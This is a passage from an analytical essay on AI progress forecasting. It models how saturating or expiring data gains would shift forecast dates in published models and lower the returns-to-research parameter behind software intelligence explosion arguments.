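| Saturating, τ = 3 years | 6.2x | 12x | 1.4x | 18x |

The curves differ only in how much they bend, which is hard to measure. Halfway through the record, constant growth and the curve with τ = 6 differ by a factor of about 1.4. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence from measurements at the start, middle and end would require knowing each multiplier to within about 12%. Patel and Han's yearly steps are much noisier than that, and one of them went backwards. New measurements would help more than further analysis of old ones, because after two more years constant growth would have added another 2.3x and the saturating curve only 1.5x.

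Some methods can't detect a slowdown. In one of the papers behind the published estimates, Ho modelled software progress as an exponential that depends only on the date, so the estimated rate is constant whatever the data. The model also implies that every company's software is equally good at any given time. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho recounts Parker Whitfill's argument that this alone could make the estimated rate up to nine times too high.

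Most of the record covers filtered web text, so even a perfect fit would give the ceiling only for that kind of data, not for rewritten text or practice tasks.

A forecaster could instead give some weight to constant growth and some to a low ceiling, then run the forecast under each. Averaging the two first would be a mistake, because it would produce a figure neither view predicts (4x, halfway between 7.9x and 2x on a logarithmic scale) and make the resulting date look much more certain than it is.

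### What published forecasts do

Published forecasts rarely include a separate data term, *D*. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older forecast of transformative AI, adjusts physical FLOP for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP", then projects when this will exceed the estimated requirement for transformative AI.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes the total depend on research. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress follows

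$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\,E_x^{\lambda}$$

where *E*ₓ is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as *A* grows. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, progress settles at λ/β times that rate on a logarithmic scale. Suppose software improves 3x a year while compute grows 5x. If compute growth falls to 2.9x and stays there, software progress eventually falls to about 2.1x. If *A* includes data, this equation links data gains to compute, so they slow when compute does and never run out on their own.

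The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), research effort improves software, with diminishing returns. That effort depends on coding labour, experiment compute and research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). The group acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress, so ln *D* is a fixed multiple of ln *A*. When AI systems speed up research in the model, they therefore speed up data gains by the same factor.

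Lifland, one of the model's developers, guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecasts "a bit", at least if AI developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. Partly for this reason, and also to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, Lifland moved the median date for an AI that can fully automate a company's coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. That shift is about as long as the 18-month delay from a data stall when software progress is 3x a year, so it could cover a moderate stall but not the worst case in the table.

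The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues repeated the caveat and made the model's output easier to compare with observed progress. In it, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. If compute grows 5x a year, software grows 10x, and data accounts for 66% of software progress, data contributes about 6 of those 15 points. If software grows 3x a year, data contributes about 4. A complete stall in data would therefore cut the rise to between 9 and 11 points a year. Lifland and colleagues take the current growth rate from the index, so their forecast would not include such a stall until it had shown up in the scores.

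In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They infer from the assessment that AI assistance has made progress 1.7x as fast as its historical rate. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave a speedup this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

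They reached this partly through simple extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept the existing model and selected only the simulations that matched the 1.7x figure, which gave a median of February 2027. This selection doesn't change the model's equations, so data still improves in proportion to algorithms in every simulation.

The form of the data term matters less over a single year. On the saturating curve with τ = 6, data gives 1.25x in the next year instead of 1.51x, a difference of about six weeks of compute growth. Only the most pessimistic assumptions change a one-year forecast much. If software progress is 10x a year and the two-thirds of it that comes from data stops overnight, the forecast slips by seven or eight months.

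However, automated research would also use up a finite stock of data gains sooner. In the saturating formula, it shortens τ but doesn't change *K*. With τ = 6 and 12x already collected, about 4.3x remains. Developers would collect 1.5x of that in the next two years at the old pace, or 2.0x if research went twice as fast, but the total available from now on would be 4.3x either way. If data gains grow in proportion to algorithmic gains, as in the AI Futures Model, faster research would instead keep increasing them.

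### Gains that expire

Multiplying the gains of successive years is also a problem. Suppose better data makes models 3x more efficient at school mathematics in one year, at web programming in the next, and at spreadsheets in the year after that. The product is 27x, but models are only 3x more efficient at each task. A forecaster who compounds such gains will greatly overestimate progress over many years.

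Some gains have lasted, such as the Transformer's, but data gains are more likely to expire. A strict data filter helps less as training runs grow, and practice data aimed at a benchmark stops mattering once the best models score nearly full marks on it. Only gains that still apply to the model and tasks being forecast belong in ln *D*.

The effect on the forecast is easy to work out. Let new data add *g* to ln *D* every year, and let a fraction δ of the accumulated gain stop applying. Then

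$$\frac{d\ln D}{dt} = g - \delta \ln D, \qquad \ln D = \frac{g}{\delta}\left(1 - e^{-\delta t}\right)$$

This is the same saturating curve, with *K* = *g*/δ and τ = 1/δ. If new data gives 1.9x every year and a sixth of the accumulated gain expires each year, the result is the τ = 6 curve with its ceiling of 51x. An endless supply of new data can therefore produce the same forecast as a finite stock. However, developers can stop paying for data once they have used up a finite stock, while expiring gains require them to keep buying new data to stay where they are.

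### Returns to software research

Data also affects arguments about whether AI systems could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which they improve AI faster and faster while compute stays roughly fixed. These arguments usually depend on a parameter called *r*, the returns to software research. In Epoch AI's definition, doubling cumulative research effort on software multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power *r*.

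Suppose AI systems do all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, that is 0.89, so a first doubling that takes 4 months leads to doublings of 3.6 and 3.2 months. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

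In its simplest form, an estimate of *r* divides the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, so past gains that can't continue make the estimate too high. If a fraction *s* of past software progress came from a source that has run out, *r* falls to (1 − *s*)*r*. With *r* at 1.2, losing just over a sixth of past progress would bring it below 1. Losing the 66% that came from data would bring it down to 0.41. Each doubling would then take 2.7 times as long as the last, so a doubling that took 4 months would be followed by one of 11 months and another of 29.

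Researchers who had been working on data could switch to model designs. If that doubled the effort on designs, efficiency would rise once by a fixed factor, and progress would then follow the lower *r*.

Two other corrections would change *r* in opposite directions. Ho points out that the estimates of *r* assume software progress of 3x a year. If the true rate is 10x, *r* should be about 2.1 times higher, the ratio of the logarithms. However, some of the measured progress came from running designs such as the Transformer at ever larger scales, and would stop if compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from Gundlach and colleagues to compare progress with growing and constant compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400x as compute grew, but would have risen only 155x if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant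 compute, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, which roughly halves the rate of progress and therefore *r*.

The next table combines these corrections, starting from the median of 1.2 and assuming that this median is based on a rate of 3x a year. Data's share of progress is 66% throughout.

| Software progress so far | What happens when compute stops growing | *r* |
|---|---|---|
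| 3x a year | All of it continues | 1.2 |
| 10x a year | All of it continues | 2.5 |
| 10x a year | Half of it stops, including half of the data gains | 1.3 |
| 10x a year | Data gains continue and half of the rest stops | 2.1 |
| 10x a year | Data gains stop and the rest continues | 0.9 |
| 10x a year | Data gains stop and so does half of the rest | 0.4 |

If software progress is 10x a year, an explosion is possible in every row where data keeps improving, but not in the two rows where it stops. Davidson thinks scale dependence distorts companies' own figures only a little. If that is right, the rows that halve some of the progress matter less, and the main comparison is between 2.5 and 0.9.

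Forethought expects a fixed handicap, which would leave *r* unchanged because it multiplies the effort needed for every doubling by the same factor. A data term that saturates lowers *r*. So the disagreement is about whether data that AI systems build for themselves keeps giving the same improvement for each doubling of effort, rather than whether that data is harder to build.

The AI Futures Project uses a different model, which produces less acceleration. With its median settings in December 2025, and with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling of the AI speed-up to research took about 20% longer than the last, though 38% of simulations showed acceleration. The model depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the group estimated this from a period of unusually easy data gains, the model is too optimistic about progress after those gains end.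 Phil Trammell also argues, in a piece published by Epoch AI, that the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining the results could hold back progress even after full automation.

Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than the earlier analyses implied, mainly because of limits on compute, but raises the possibility that data could get around those limits. Better practice tasks might improve models without larger training runs, so AI systems might set off an explosion just by building such tasks. If the cost of building a task stays constant, this would happen only if each doubling of the number of tasks more than doubled the compute multiplier. The public experiments that increase the number of environments measure gains in benchmark points rather than compute multipliers, so they can't show whether this condition holds.
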